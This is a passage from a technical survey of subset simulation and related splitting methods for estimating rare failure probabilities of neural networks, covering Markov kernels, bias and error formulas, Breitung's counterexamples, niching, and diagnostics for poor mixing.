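| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 7.0 | 680 | 4,800 | 1,000 |

So the search uses four to five times as many calls as a well-chosen fixed step. One elliptical move refreshes the score about as well as one tuned pCN move, leaving a correlation of 2/3 between successive scores compared with about 0.72. Starting from a shorter arc placed at random around x would save calls, but its length is again a step size to choose.

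The elliptical move has no step size to adapt, so it is most useful where tuning is unsafe or impossible, as in a Last Particle run with N = 2. In a larger run, an occasional elliptical move among the pCN moves would free particles that are stuck because the shared step size is too large for them.

Elliptical slice sampling does little to help the chain move between separate failure regions. The ellipse passes through ξ, an independent draw from π0, so in principle it can reach anywhere. But the chance that it crosses an unrelated region far away is roughly as small as that region's probability.

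### Waiting for the slowest chain

A graphics processor runs many chains in lockstep, so a round of moves lasts as long as its slowest chain. Yallup and colleagues found that evaluations per line move had a standard deviation of only 1.2, while their random walk needed 20 to 25 evaluations per successful move, with a standard deviation above 30. They count the smaller variation in favour of slice sampling.

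That comparison applies only if a chain repeats proposals until one is accepted. A Metropolis chain with a fixed number of moves counts each rejection as a move, so all chains make the same number of calls and none has to wait for another. The number of calls varies more for elliptical moves than for line moves, and among 1,000 particles the slowest will often need well over ten.

Batching makes larger populations practical. On the credit-scoring problem, with half the population replaced at a time, increasing the number of particles from 100 to 4,000 lengthened the run from 8.2 to only 12.6 seconds and reduced the estimated error from 0.80 to 0.13. Replacing 500 particles at a time instead of 10 cut the running time from 194 to 10 seconds. These gains depend on a likelihood that takes very little memory and computation. A large image network fills the processor with far fewer inputs, as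 the DenseNet of Webb and colleagues did.

### Updating one block at a time

Line moves also take less computation if the level can be tested without recomputing the whole score. *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* (Yallup, 2026) does this for models whose log-likelihood is a sum of local terms, such as a model of a catalogue of J galaxies, each with its own parameters and data.

Let S be the current sum of the terms and L the threshold. If only block k changes, the new sum exceeds L exactly when the block's new term exceeds

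Bk = L − S + (the block's current term).

The program stores S and every term, so it can test the level by computing one term instead of J. It runs a short slice update on each block in turn, and separately updates the parameters that all blocks share. The work for a sweep over all blocks is then proportional to J instead of J², a thousandfold reduction with 1,000 galaxies. Yallup ran the method on problems with up to about 2,500 dimensions.

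A deep network's score generally can't be written as such a sum. Changing one pixel changes the first layer and then nearly everything after it. In the MNIST network of Webb and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, storing the first layer's sums would cut the multiplications for a one-pixel update from about 269,000 to 68,000. A sweep over all 784 pixels would still take the work of about 200 full network calls, even with one evaluation per pixel. In a convolutional network, the early layers respond only near the changed pixel, but the later layers combine the whole image. Without a useful decomposition, the method falls back on ordinary joint moves. It could help where the score is a sum, for example over video frames that the network processes separately.

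### Stretching towards and away from other particles

The population also contains information about the shape of the region. Yallup and colleagues use it by drawing their line directions from a Gaussian with the particles' covariance. Ensemble moves go further and build the proposal directly from another particle's position. In 2021 Shields, Giovanis and Sundar brought the best-known of these, the stretch move, into subset simulation for input distributions that are strongly non-Gaussian or very elongated. To move particle x:

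1. Pick another particle y at random, and draw a factor z between 1/2 and 2 with density proportional to 1/√z.
2. Propose x′ = y + z(x − y), a point on the line through the two particles.
3. Keep x′ as a candidate with probability min(1, z^(d−1) π0(x′)/π0(x)).
4. Run the network on the candidate and go there if its score exceeds L. Otherwise stay at x.

The factor z^(d−1) corrects for the change in volume caused by stretching. The move is affine invariant, like the Langevin dynamics of Chakraborty and colleagues, so a badly scaled distribution does not have to be transformed first.

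Image noise rarely needs that help, and the move has two serious problems in high dimensions. One is that the density test rejects most proposals. For two independent Gaussian particles and a factor z = 1 + δ, the acceptance rate is about 2Φ(−|δ|√(3d)/2), so only factors within about 1/√d of 1 have a good chance of acceptance. On an MNIST image, about 5% of proposals pass the test, and those change each pixel by only about 0.05 standard deviations. On an ImageNet photograph, 0.3% pass.

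More fundamentally, stretch moves, like those dynamics, can never leave the space that the particles span, which has at most N − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the first level leaves 100 survivors, and every later particle lies in the same 99-dimensional plane. The run therefore cannot explore most directions in an MNIST image. To span the whole space for an ImageNet photograph at ρ = 0.1, a run would need about 1.5 million particles. Adding pCN moves would restore the missing directions, but pCN would then do most of the exploring.

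### A learned drift with an exact correction

A hard threshold has no useful gradient, as the section on Langevin moves explained. In *Neural Transport Nested Sampling*, Yallup and Handley (2026) learn a substitute from the particles by training a neural network with flow matching, a technique from generative modelling. Training draws a point x0 from a Gaussian and a surviving particle x1, then picks a random point on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict x1 − x0 from that point, and so learns the direction towards the surviving particles.

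The sampler uses the prediction v(x) at the halfway fraction as the drift of a Langevin move,

x′ = x + εv(x) + √(2ε) ξ,

where ε sets the step size. It accepts x′ according to the Metropolis–Hastings rule for π0, provided that x′ is also above the level. Both proposal densities in the rule are plain Gaussians, so a candidate takes one pass through the learned network and at most one evaluation of the score. The score's own gradient never enters. A poor drift lowers the acceptance rate but does not change the distribution that the kernel preserves.

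That guarantee assumes that the drift is fixed independently of the particle being moved. In the algorithm, however, the network is trained on the same particles that start the chains. If it partly memorised them, it could pull each particle back towards its starting point, and the correction would not fully remove the resulting dependence. The effect is probably small with many particles, but this is less clear with few particles in many dimensions.

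The benchmarks are clusters of atoms or particles, and the score is the negative of the energy. The largest has 55 atoms with three coordinates each, or 165 dimensions. Yallup and Handley compared the learned kernel with hit-and-run slice sampling. Both methods used a population of 2,048 samples and replaced half of them at each level. The energy error is the distance between the sampled energies and those from long reference chains.

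| | Learned drift | Slice sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error | 4.0 ± 2.0 | 25.7 ± 19.4 |
| Log constant | 233.9 ± 0.8 | 230.7 ± 11.6 |
| Energy evaluations | 80 million | 482 million |
| Running time | 5.4 hours | 2.4 minutes |

The scatter in the log constant matters most for splitting, because it corresponds to the scatter in log p. A standard deviation of 11.6 in the log means a factor of about 100,000 in the estimate, while 0.8 means a factor of a little more than 2. Doubling the slice sampler's population moved its average from 230.7 to 243.0, so the average had not converged.

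The learned kernel also did better than three neural samplers that regress on energy gradients. Those samplers had energy errors between 36 and 48, and all three hit a 12-hour limit. However, two of them used only about 300,000 energy evaluations, which would matter more if each evaluation took a lot of compute.

An independent calculation roughly agrees with the learned kernel's constants. It gave 148.8 ± 0.4 for the change in the log constant between two temperatures, while one run of the learned kernel gave 147.5 ± 0.4. The same gap in the log of a failure probability would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 3.5.

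Training takes most of the 5.4 hours, because the network trains again at every level. Dividing the extra time by the number of evaluations saved gives a break-even point of about 48 microseconds per evaluation. Image classifiers can take much longer than that. The MobileNet runs of Tit and colleagues took about 15 milliseconds per call, with almost no batching. On running time alone, a learned drift could be worthwhile for a large network.

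It is unclear whether the flow would learn anything useful in 150,528 dimensions. The network in these tests had the symmetries of the atoms built in, so it did not have to learn that rotating a cluster or swapping two atoms changes nothing. Noise around a photograph has no comparable symmetry, and about 1,000 survivors are few examples for so many dimensions. When the flow proposed complete new inputs instead of supplying a drift, the chains accepted 15 to 37% of them on a 39-dimensional cluster and less than 1% in 165 dimensions. Chains on images may therefore reject nearly all global learned proposals.

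The local version worked best at a target acceptance rate of 30%. Raising the target to 50% nearly tripled the scatter of the log constant. Both targets are below the 57% that suits smooth densities, so longer steps with more rejections again work better with a hard edge.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation on embeddings to estimate how often attacks get past a language model's safety training. Its conditional move starts Markov chains from the surviving samples and restricts them to scores above the level. The paper does not specify a proposal distribution, so its results don't help in choosing a kernel.

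## How correlated particles distort the estimate

A splitting run that mixes poorly usually underestimates the failure probability. The average over very many such runs can still be exactly right, because a few of them overestimate it by enough to make up the difference.

### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Suppose the user fixes the levels in advance, the first particles come from π0, and the kernel leaves each conditional distribution invariant. Bect and colleagues point out that the estimate is then unbiased. To see why, take any function f of the input and follow the quantity

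(product of the survival fractions so far) × (average of f over the current particles).

The average of f over the current particles, multiplied by all the survival fractions so far, has an expected value equal to the average of f under π0 with inputs below the current level counted as zero. This holds for the first particles because they are drawn from π0. Suppose it holds at one level, and the program then resamples the survivors of the next level and moves each copy. Given the old particles, the expected average of f over the new ones is the survivors' average of Kf, where Kf(x) is the expected value of f after the moves from x. Multiplying by the new survival fraction gives the average of Kf over all the old particles, with those below the new level counted as zero. The expected value at the new level is therefore the π0-average of Kf with inputs below that level counted as zero. Replacing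 Kf with f leaves this average unchanged because the kernel leaves the conditional distribution invariant. With f = 1 at the last level, the expected value is p.

The argument doesn't depend on how far the particles move, so it also holds for a kernel that returns every particle unchanged. With that kernel, if each survivor is copied the same number of times, the product of the survival fractions is the fraction of the original draws that were failures, which is the crude Monte Carlo estimate. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 particles, 99.9% of runs return zero and about one in 1,000 returns 0.001. The average is still 10⁻⁶, the true probability.

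Estimates can also be skewed when subset simulation works. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) ran a textbook example 500 times in which failure occurs when the product of two Gaussian inputs exceeds a threshold. The estimates were far from normally distributed, but their logarithms were close to normal. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate is therefore misleading, and Breitung recommends computing the interval for the logarithm instead.

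The proof fails for adaptive levels, because each level depends on the scores of the same particles that the program counts. Wang and colleagues put the resulting bias at order 1/N, which is small next to a random error of order 1/√N. They attribute the bias partly to correlation between particles. With fixed levels, correlation can bias individual factors, but the proof shows that the product remains unbiased. Breitung objects that the bias could build up from level to level, and he knew of no large simulation study that had checked this. Wang and colleagues' averages over 500 runs were accurate, which is some reassurance, but only for a linear score.

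### The usual error formula

A user with a single run needs an error estimate from that run. The standard one, which goes back to Au and Beck, applies to the version of subset simulation that keeps every state of every chain. For a level with conditional probability P, the squared coefficient of variation is

δ² = (1 − P)/(PN) × (1 + γ), with γ = 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r(k), summed over k = 1, …, n − 1.

Here n is the number of states in each chain, and r(k) is the correlation between the above-or-below outcomes of two states k steps apart in the same chain. The program estimates r(k) from the chains and sums δ² over the levels.

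With p = 10⁻⁶, six levels at P = 0.1, and N = 1,000, independent particles have γ = 0, so each level contributes 0.009 and the coefficient of variation is √0.054, or about 0.23. If the chains never move, every r(k) = 1, and with n = 10 this makes γ = 9. The first level uses independent draws and still contributes 0.009, but the other five contribute 0.09 each, so the formula gives a coefficient of variation of √0.459, or about 0.68.

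With fixed levels and equal copying, however, the frozen run is equivalent to crude sampling with 1,000 draws, so its coefficient of variation is √1,000, or about 32. The reported error is too small by a factor of almost 50.

The formula goes wrong because it counts correlation only within each chain and assumes that the seeds of different chains are independent. In the frozen run, the seeds are themselves copies. About 100 distinct inputs clear the first level and about 10 clear the second, but the formula still counts 100 independent chains at each level. The exact error of crude sampling splits into one term per level, which can be compared with the formula:

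| Level | Expected number of distinct inputs before it | Contribution in the formula | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 900 |

The formula matches the true contribution exactly at the first two levels, because no seeds share an ancestor yet. After that, the true contribution grows tenfold per level while the formula's value stays the same.

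Breitung derives a more general formula that includes the correlation between the estimates at different levels, but it doesn't close the gap here. The errors in the formula's column are already too small at the individual levels. Even if all six estimates were perfectly correlated, those errors would add up to a coefficient of variation of only about 1.6.

### How much copying is too much

Real chains are rarely frozen. To model the cases between frozen chains and independent draws, suppose a round of moves leaves each particle an exact copy of its seed with probability c, and otherwise replaces it with an independent draw from the conditional distribution. The levels are fixed, and the program resamples at random. For the same six-level problem, the table gives the coefficient of variation to leading order in 1/N, and the value obtained by counting only the correlation between copies of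 the same seed.

| Chance c of remaining a copy | Counting only copies of the same seed | All shared ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 33 |

The two columns diverge somewhere between c = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Two particles with a common ancestor k levels back are both still copies of it with probability c²ᵏ, while an input that clears k further levels carries 1/ρᵏ times its original weight, where ρ is the survival rate. A common ancestor's contribution therefore changes by a factor of c²/ρ for each level further back it is. At ρ = 0.1, the contribution shrinks toward zero if c is below about 0.32 and grows exponentially if c is above it.

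Zuev and colleagues write that correlated samples cause some loss of efficiency, which is a fair description below the threshold. Above it, the number of particles needed for a given accuracy grows as a power of 1/p, which splitting was meant to avoid.

### How a stuck chain certifies a network

Having an unbiased estimate does not help a test based only on whether a run reached a failure. The Last Particle test of Tit and colleagues is such a test, so its result depends on what a typical run does.

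Suppose every refresh returns an exact copy. With two particles, the first replacement turns the lower one into a copy of the higher one. Both then have the same score, which never changes, so the run reaches its limit and certifies the network unless one of the two initial draws was already a failure. A network that fails on 1% of inputs would therefore pass with probability 0.99², or about 98%, however small the critical probability is.

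The copying model covers the cases between this extreme and perfect refreshing. The table uses the earlier setting of two particles, a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a limit of 64 replacements. Each entry is the average of −log π0(h > L) at the limit, converted back into a probability.

| Share of refreshes that return a copy | Probability above the level after 64 iterations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
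| 50% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 0.2 |

At 50%, the margin that provides the 1% guarantee is nearly gone. At 90%, the test typically certifies networks that fail once in 10,000 inputs. The step-size tuning of Tit and colleagues should make 40 consecutive rejections rare. But near-copies also bias the test toward certification, because the level rises less per iteration than the theory assumes.

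This might explain the nine disputed ACAS Xu certifications, which Tit and colleagues attribute to the critical probability. The ten identical runs per network are weak evidence either way. If the chains in each network could reach the failures from only a thousandth of the inputs, a run with two particles would have a 0.2% chance of starting a particle there, and there would be an 84% chance that all 90 runs missed the failures.

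The size of the regions is more informative. Networks usually compute in single precision, where numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. That spacing is a thousand times the width of the cube that corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Nine failure regions that small would be surprising, unless the counterexamples violate the property by an amount close to the solver's rounding error. Stuck chains therefore seem the more likely explanation for at least some of the nine. The published results can't confirm this, but sampling a small box around each of the verifier's counterexamples could. If half the inputs in a box with sides of 10⁻³ of the range were failures, p would be at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the critical probability could not be the explanation.

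### Two regions with no way across

Chains can also mix well within one part of the input space and never reach another. Suppose 99.9% of inputs belong to region A and 0.1% to region B, no chain crosses between them, and the ladder has nine fixed levels. In A, a tenth of the particles that reach each level clear it, so A contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability. In B, every input clears the first six levels and a tenth of those remaining clear each of the last three, so B contributes 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶, which is nearly all of the failure probability.

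A particle that starts in B survives six levels, and its descendants soon take over the population. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many initial particles are in B. The table leaves out the other random errors.

| Particles N | Runs with no particle in B | What the runs report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10⁻⁹ in most runs, 10⁻⁵ or more in the rest |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10⁻⁹ in over a third, 10⁻⁶ or a small multiple in the rest |
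| 10,000 | 0.005% | usually within a third or so of 10⁻⁶ |

The estimate is correct on average for any number of particles N. With 100 particles, however, nine out of ten runs underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 1,000, and those runs give similar estimates.

Only more particles help here, because the kernel can't cross however many moves it makes. In the earlier example, where a rare crossing was possible, long chains worked better. As a rough rule, a population needs several times 1/w particles, where w is the important region's smallest share of the inputs above any level. In this example, w is 0.1%, which is the share at the start. In other cases the share can be smallest at an intermediate level, which is harder to foresee.

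### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung built small problems in which the scores first lead the particles the wrong way. One has two standard Gaussian inputs, with failure when x₁ > 4 or x₂ > 5. The true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from x₁. The score is the larger of two pieces:

- 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 beyond it;
- x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

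The second piece rises quickly at first and then slowly, and the first piece does the opposite. Working out the Gaussian probabilities shows how the balance shifts along the way:

| Probability above the level | Share that is there because of x₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (failure) | 99% |

Breitung used 500 particles per level and kept a tenth of them. At the second level, an average of only 0.5 of the 50 survivors would have a large x₁, so about 60% of runs would have no such survivors and would end near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the probability that x₂ > 5. The two arms of the region above the level connect where both inputs are large, but a chain almost never goes there.

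The scale of the score can also affect the estimate. In another example, failure means x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4, and subset simulation correctly estimates the probability as about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ when both parts of the score are linear. Breitung replaced the second part with an S-shaped logistic function that crosses zero at the same place. He reports that the particles then moved towards x₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 110 times too low.

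The formula as printed should not produce this effect. For safe inputs, the logistic part lies between −0.5 and 0, while the linear part is typically near −5, so the logistic part determines nearly every score, and it ranks inputs exactly as x₂ does. The effect would appear if the logistic part were ten times as large. On average, only about 0.6 particles out of the initial 500 would then clear the first level because of a low x₂, and a large share of runs would miss the main failure region. The warning still applies to networks when a score takes the maximum over several safety properties measured on different scales. Rescaling one property changes which failures the particles find, although the failures themselves stay the same.

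In a third example, failure requires |x₁x₂| > 15, which gives four identical regions, one in each quadrant. Of 50 runs, 9 ended with particles in all four regions, 29 in three, 11 in two and 1 in only one. Missing regions should not bias the estimate in this problem, although Breitung argues that they may lead to systematic underestimation. The chance of reaching the next level is the same in every quadrant, so each factor is estimated correctly wherever the particles are. The example does show that a population of 500 can easily lose whole regions by chance. This is harmful when a lost region would have dominated at later levels, or when the user wants a list of the ways a network can fail.

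Breitung accepts that more particles or more runs would solve each of his examples, but he objects that users can't tell from the output when they need more. He recommends using subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result, and prefers first- and second-order reliability methods. Those methods require finding the most likely failure points, which is also difficult when the input has thousands of pixels and the decision boundary is very irregular.

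### Niching

Evolutionary algorithms face a similar problem when a function has several peaks, and their designers use niching techniques to keep part of the population near each one. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Niching Subset Simulation*, brought the idea to subset simulation. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use it to find the failure regions first and estimate their probability afterwards. The search works as follows:

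1. Draw one input and run a chain of ten states from it. Make the highest score the new level, start the next chain from that state, and continue until the chain finds a failure or stops making progress.
2. Store the end point as the representative of its niche.
3. Start again from a new input, and from now on reject any point in a niche that already has a representative. Two points count as belonging to the same niche if the score at their midpoint is at least as high as the lower of their two scores.
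4. If new starting points keep landing in old niches, add more and more noise to them. Stop when even this fails, or when the search has found a set number of failures, ten by default.

The method then runs a chain from each failure it found and fits a mixture distribution to all the chains. A chain stuck in one niche provides no information about how probable that niche is, so the method corrects the weights of the mixture components. It then computes the final estimate by importance sampling from the mixture.

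Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared it with sequential importance sampling, which used softened thresholds, adaptive pCN moves and 2,000 particles per stage. The test problems included Breitung's two-piece score, another of his examples with a valley between the typical inputs and the main failure region, two masses on springs with two disconnected failure sets, and a vehicle suspension. The table covers the 300-dimensional versions, with 100 runs each.

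| Problem | Reference probability | Soft thresholds: mean | Coefficient of variation | Niching: mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece score | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 |
| Valley | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 |
| Springs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 |
| Suspension | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 |

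In the first three rows, the soft-threshold method's estimates are about right on average, but an estimate from a single run is nearly useless. For the two-dimensional version of the two-piece score, a plot of the estimates has two peaks, one for the runs that found the main failure region and one for those that did not. In the original three-dimensional suspension problem, none of the method's 100 runs produced a failure.

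Niching used about two to five times as many evaluations in 300 dimensions. On the two-piece score, it used 24,400 instead of 12,500, but matching its accuracy by averaging soft-threshold runs would take over 7 million.

These results may not carry over to image classifiers. The 300 dimensions are artificial, because each original input variable is a scaled sum of many new ones and the score still depends on only two or three combinations of them. The default number of chain moves is also proportional to the dimension. The first update alone takes 30 moves per dimension, or about 23,500 for an MNIST image and 4.5 million for an ImageNet photograph.

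The midpoint test may fail on noisy images too. Averaging two independent noise patterns weakens the noise by a factor of √2, so a classifier is more likely to be right at the midpoint. The test could then detect a valley between almost any two failures, even within one connected region, and quickly reach its limit of ten niches. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the method is almost certain to underestimate p if there are more important niches than the limit allows. They suggest rerunning with a higher limit when the estimated number of niches is close to the current one.

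*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) also addresses failure regions with several parts and stresses the value of estimating how much each part contributes to p.

### What convergence proofs ask of the kernel

Bect and colleagues give the simple error formula, with γ = 0, for many particles and a kernel that mixes well. Bounding the error requires defining "mixes well", and the usual condition is strict.

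Aylwin and Pinto (2026), in *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities*, analyse a close relative of splitting. Their inputs lie in a bounded set, the score comes from a differential equation solved on finer and finer grids, and the particles close in on the failure boundary from both sides instead of climbing past it. The loop of copying survivors and moving them with a rejecting kernel is the same. Their proof requires a constant c > 0 such that, for any two inputs x and y in the current region and any set S,

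(chance of moving from x into S) ≥ c × (chance of moving from y into S).

The relative error after ℓ levels is then at most a multiple of √((ℓ + 1)/N), so errors do not compound as they do in the copying model with c above 0.32.

Aylwin and Pinto write that their kernel clearly satisfies the condition because its proposal densities are bounded above and below, but a kernel that can reject does not satisfy it. If S contains only the point y, a chain at y stays in S whenever it rejects, which has positive probability. From any other point x, a continuous proposal has probability zero of landing exactly on y. Applying the kernel three times per level, as in their experiments, doesn't fix this, because it can reject all three times. Their experiments, with two and eight inputs, still show the predicted convergence rates, so the flaw is probably in the condition rather than the method.

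The coupling proof of Tit and colleagues uses a weaker condition that allows rejections. Every move must have a probability of at least ε of landing at a point that does not depend on where the move started. After t moves, the chance that a particle still depends on its seed is then at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With this bound as the copying probability in the model above, keeping it below 0.32 takes about 1.15/ε moves, or 11,500 if ε is 10⁻⁴. If some part of the region is out of reach, ε is zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

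In hundreds of dimensions, ε is usually far too small to be a useful guide, as the earlier calculation for pCN showed.

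## Detecting poor mixing

No theorem gives the number of moves that a particular network needs, so the user has to judge it from the run. Yallup and Handley note about their own sampler that even with an exactly invariant kernel, the finite number of moves may still be too few. Some checks use only numbers that the run has already produced, while others need more runs or a second method.

### Acceptance rates and distance moved

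The program should record the acceptance rate separately at each level, because a step that works at 10⁻² may fail at 10⁻¹⁰.

The average acceptance rate can look healthy even when some particles are stuck. Suppose 90% of the particles accept 55% of their candidates, while the rest are in a narrow pocket and accept 1%. The overall rate is about 50%, but after 20 moves, 82% of the particles in the pocket have not moved and are still exact copies. Counting the particles that have accepted no candidates would reveal the problem.

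A high rate can also come from steps that are too short to improve mixing much. *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the example of a single slice-sampling move, which guarantees that every particle is unique but may shift it only a tiny distance. The paper therefore chooses the number of moves based on how far particles travel, with the average distance between particles as the target.

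*Relative Jump Distance* (Buchner, 2024) divides the distance between the start and end of a walk by a typical distance between neighbouring particles. Buchner recommends trusting a run if this ratio exceeds 1 for most walks. In an analysis of the gravitational-wave event GW170817, 12% of walks passed with 7 steps and 51% with 112 steps, and the 7-step run gave a much narrower range of distances to the source. The rule can be too lenient. On a curved ridge in 20 dimensions, 51% of walks passed with 40 steps, although Buchner considers the result unconverged below about 500 steps.

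The threshold has to change for images. Two unrelated Gaussian inputs in d dimensions are almost exactly √(2d) apart. If a particle's coordinates have correlation r with its seed's, the two are about √(2(1 − r)d) apart. The ratio of the second distance to the first is then √(1 − r), which is rarely much above 1 even after a perfect refresh. A ratio of 0.9 still means a correlation of 0.19.

### Correlation with the seed

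The correlation between the particles' scores after t moves and the scores of their seeds measures how well the scores mix. With 1,000 particles, chance produces correlations of about ±0.03, so a correlation of 0.2 shows that the scores still depend on those of the seeds.

The same calculation on the input coordinates can give a very different result, because scores often refresh much faster than the rest of the input. Averaging over thousands of pixels makes the input correlation very precise, but many of those pixels may have no influence on the network. Network features, such as the outputs for all classes and the activations of the last hidden layer, are a useful compromise. The forward pass that scored the particle already computes them, so they need no extra calls.

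For a classifier, the program can also record which wrong class has the highest output for each particle. If the chains almost never change that class, the mix of failure types at a level comes largely from the seeds.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove independence. A coordinate that keeps its size but flips its sign at random has no correlation with its starting value, so the correlation between squared values is worth checking too. If the whole population is inside one region, all these correlations can fall to zero even though no chain has found a second region.

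### Counting ancestors

One way to check for poor mixing is to number the initial particles, have every copy inherit its parent's number, and count the distinct numbers among the survivors at each level. A low count is a warning because shared ancestry can greatly increase the error of the estimate.

The number of distinct ancestors falls even with perfect mixing, because some families die out by chance, so it needs a benchmark. With 1,000 particles and 100 survivors per level, perfect mixing makes each survivor's seed a random choice from the previous 100 survivors. If the current survivors trace back to j distinct ancestors at one level, the expected number at the level before is 100(1 − 0.99ʲ).

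| Level | Ancestors, independent refreshes | Ancestors, frozen chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 63 | 10 |
| 3 | 47 | 1 |
| 4 | 38 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 1 |

In the copying model of the previous section, the count at level 2 is about 59 if 20% of refreshes return exact copies, 45 if 50% do, and 26 if 80% do. A count well below the benchmark means that some families keep an advantage, either because their members are still near-copies with high scores or because they started in a part of the input space where scores rise more easily and their chains don't leave it.

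The count can look perfect even when the particles are nearly identical in every coordinate that does not yet affect the score. It also gives no information about regions without particles. Nor is it informative for a Last Particle run with N = 2, because both particles share an ancestor after the first replacement.

### The insertion-rank test

In *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics*, Fowlie, Handley and Su (2020) proposed a test that needs only the scores from a single run. If a new particle is an independent draw from the conditional distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the other particles' scores, because all the particles are draws from the same distribution.

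In splitting, this applies most directly to the Last Particle algorithm. Suppose N = 11. After a replacement, leave out the seed and rank the refreshed copy among the other nine particles. If their scores are

−0.48, −0.45, −0.41, −0.36, −0.33, −0.27, −0.20, −0.12, −0.05

and the refreshed copy scores −0.35, four scores lie below it and its rank is 4. The possible ranks are 0 to 9, with an expected average of 4.5. Suppose 30 replacements give these ranks:

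| Rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ranks O add up to 90, so their average is 3. Buchner's survey *Nested sampling methods* gives a simple statistic for n ranks with m possible values:

z = (Σ(2O + 1)/m − n) / √(n/3).

Here z = (21 − 30)/√10 = −2.8. A correct sampler would produce a deviation this large in about 0.4% of runs. The negative sign means that refreshed particles land too close to the level, so the estimated failure probability will be too low.

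Small distortions take many ranks to detect. If refreshed particles never land in the top 4% of ranks, the expected z reaches −3 only after about 1,900 replacements. In the survey's simulations of this case with 1,000 ranks, |z| exceeded 3 20% of the time, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Fowlie and colleagues used detected the distortion 13% of the time.

Subset simulation needs a different calculation because all 1,000 refreshed particles are ranked against the same 100 survivors, so their ranks are not independent. Treating them as independent would inflate z by a factor of about 3.3. The standard Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples by their ranks, accounts for this dependence.

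**A frozen chain passes the test.** If the copy never moves, it has the same rank as its seed. The seed was chosen at random, so that rank is uniform, provided that ties are broken at random. The test checks whether refreshed particles have the right distribution relative to the others, but it gives little information about whether they depend on their seeds.

This weakness appears in published tests. Fowlie and colleagues ran the slice sampler PolyChord 100 times on a 50-dimensional Gaussian with half the recommended number of moves. The log constant was too low by 2.48 on average, a factor of 12, but the median p-value of 0.49 gave no sign of a problem. In Buchner's 20-dimensional ridge problem, the ranks looked uniform at every setting from 20 to 2,560 steps.

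Correlating the refreshed copy's rank with the seed's rank among the same nine particles reveals some of the poor mixing that the copy's rank alone misses. The correlation is near zero when refreshes are independent and 1 when chains are frozen.

The original test remains useful for finding kernels that do not preserve the conditional distribution. Ranks from before and after a fault can hide it if it appears halfway through a run, so Fowlie and colleagues also test the run in chunks and correct the smallest p-value for the number of chunks. MultiNest, which draws new particles from ellipsoids instead of using chains, overestimated the log constant by 2.08 on the 50-dimensional Gaussian at its strictest setting. The median p-value was 0.38 for whole runs but about 10⁻²³ for chunks. *Importance nested sampling with normalising flows* (2023) instead pooled the p-values of 50 runs, which should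 be uniform, and found that they were not uniform in the cases where the sampler overestimated the constant.

Tied scores also trigger the test. In single precision, a classifier's probability for the right class rounds to 1 once its logit is about 17 above the others, which is another reason to compute the score from logits.

### Doubling the number of moves

Running the algorithm with t moves and again with 2t, then comparing the average estimates, can reveal poor mixing. In the PolyChord example, doubling the moves from 50 to 100 reduced the error in the log constant from −2.48 to −0.05, so this check detected a failure that the rank test missed. Buchner advises doubling once more than seems necessary.

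The comparison has to allow for random error. If each run has a coefficient of variation of 30%, ten runs at each setting leave an error of about 13% in the ratio of the two average estimates, so a change of less than about 30% could be chance. Comparing the running estimates level by level helps show where the chains first need more moves, which is the level at which the estimates separate.

Doubling the number of moves t works well as a test when chains cross between regions slowly. In the earlier example with one crossing per 10,000 moves, increasing t from 10 to 20 would roughly double the estimate. But if only one move in a billion crosses, 1,000 particles making 100 moves at each of five levels have a 0.05% chance of a single crossing. Doubling t raises this chance to only 0.1%, so the two estimates will almost certainly agree despite the poor mixing.

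### Independent runs that all miss the same region

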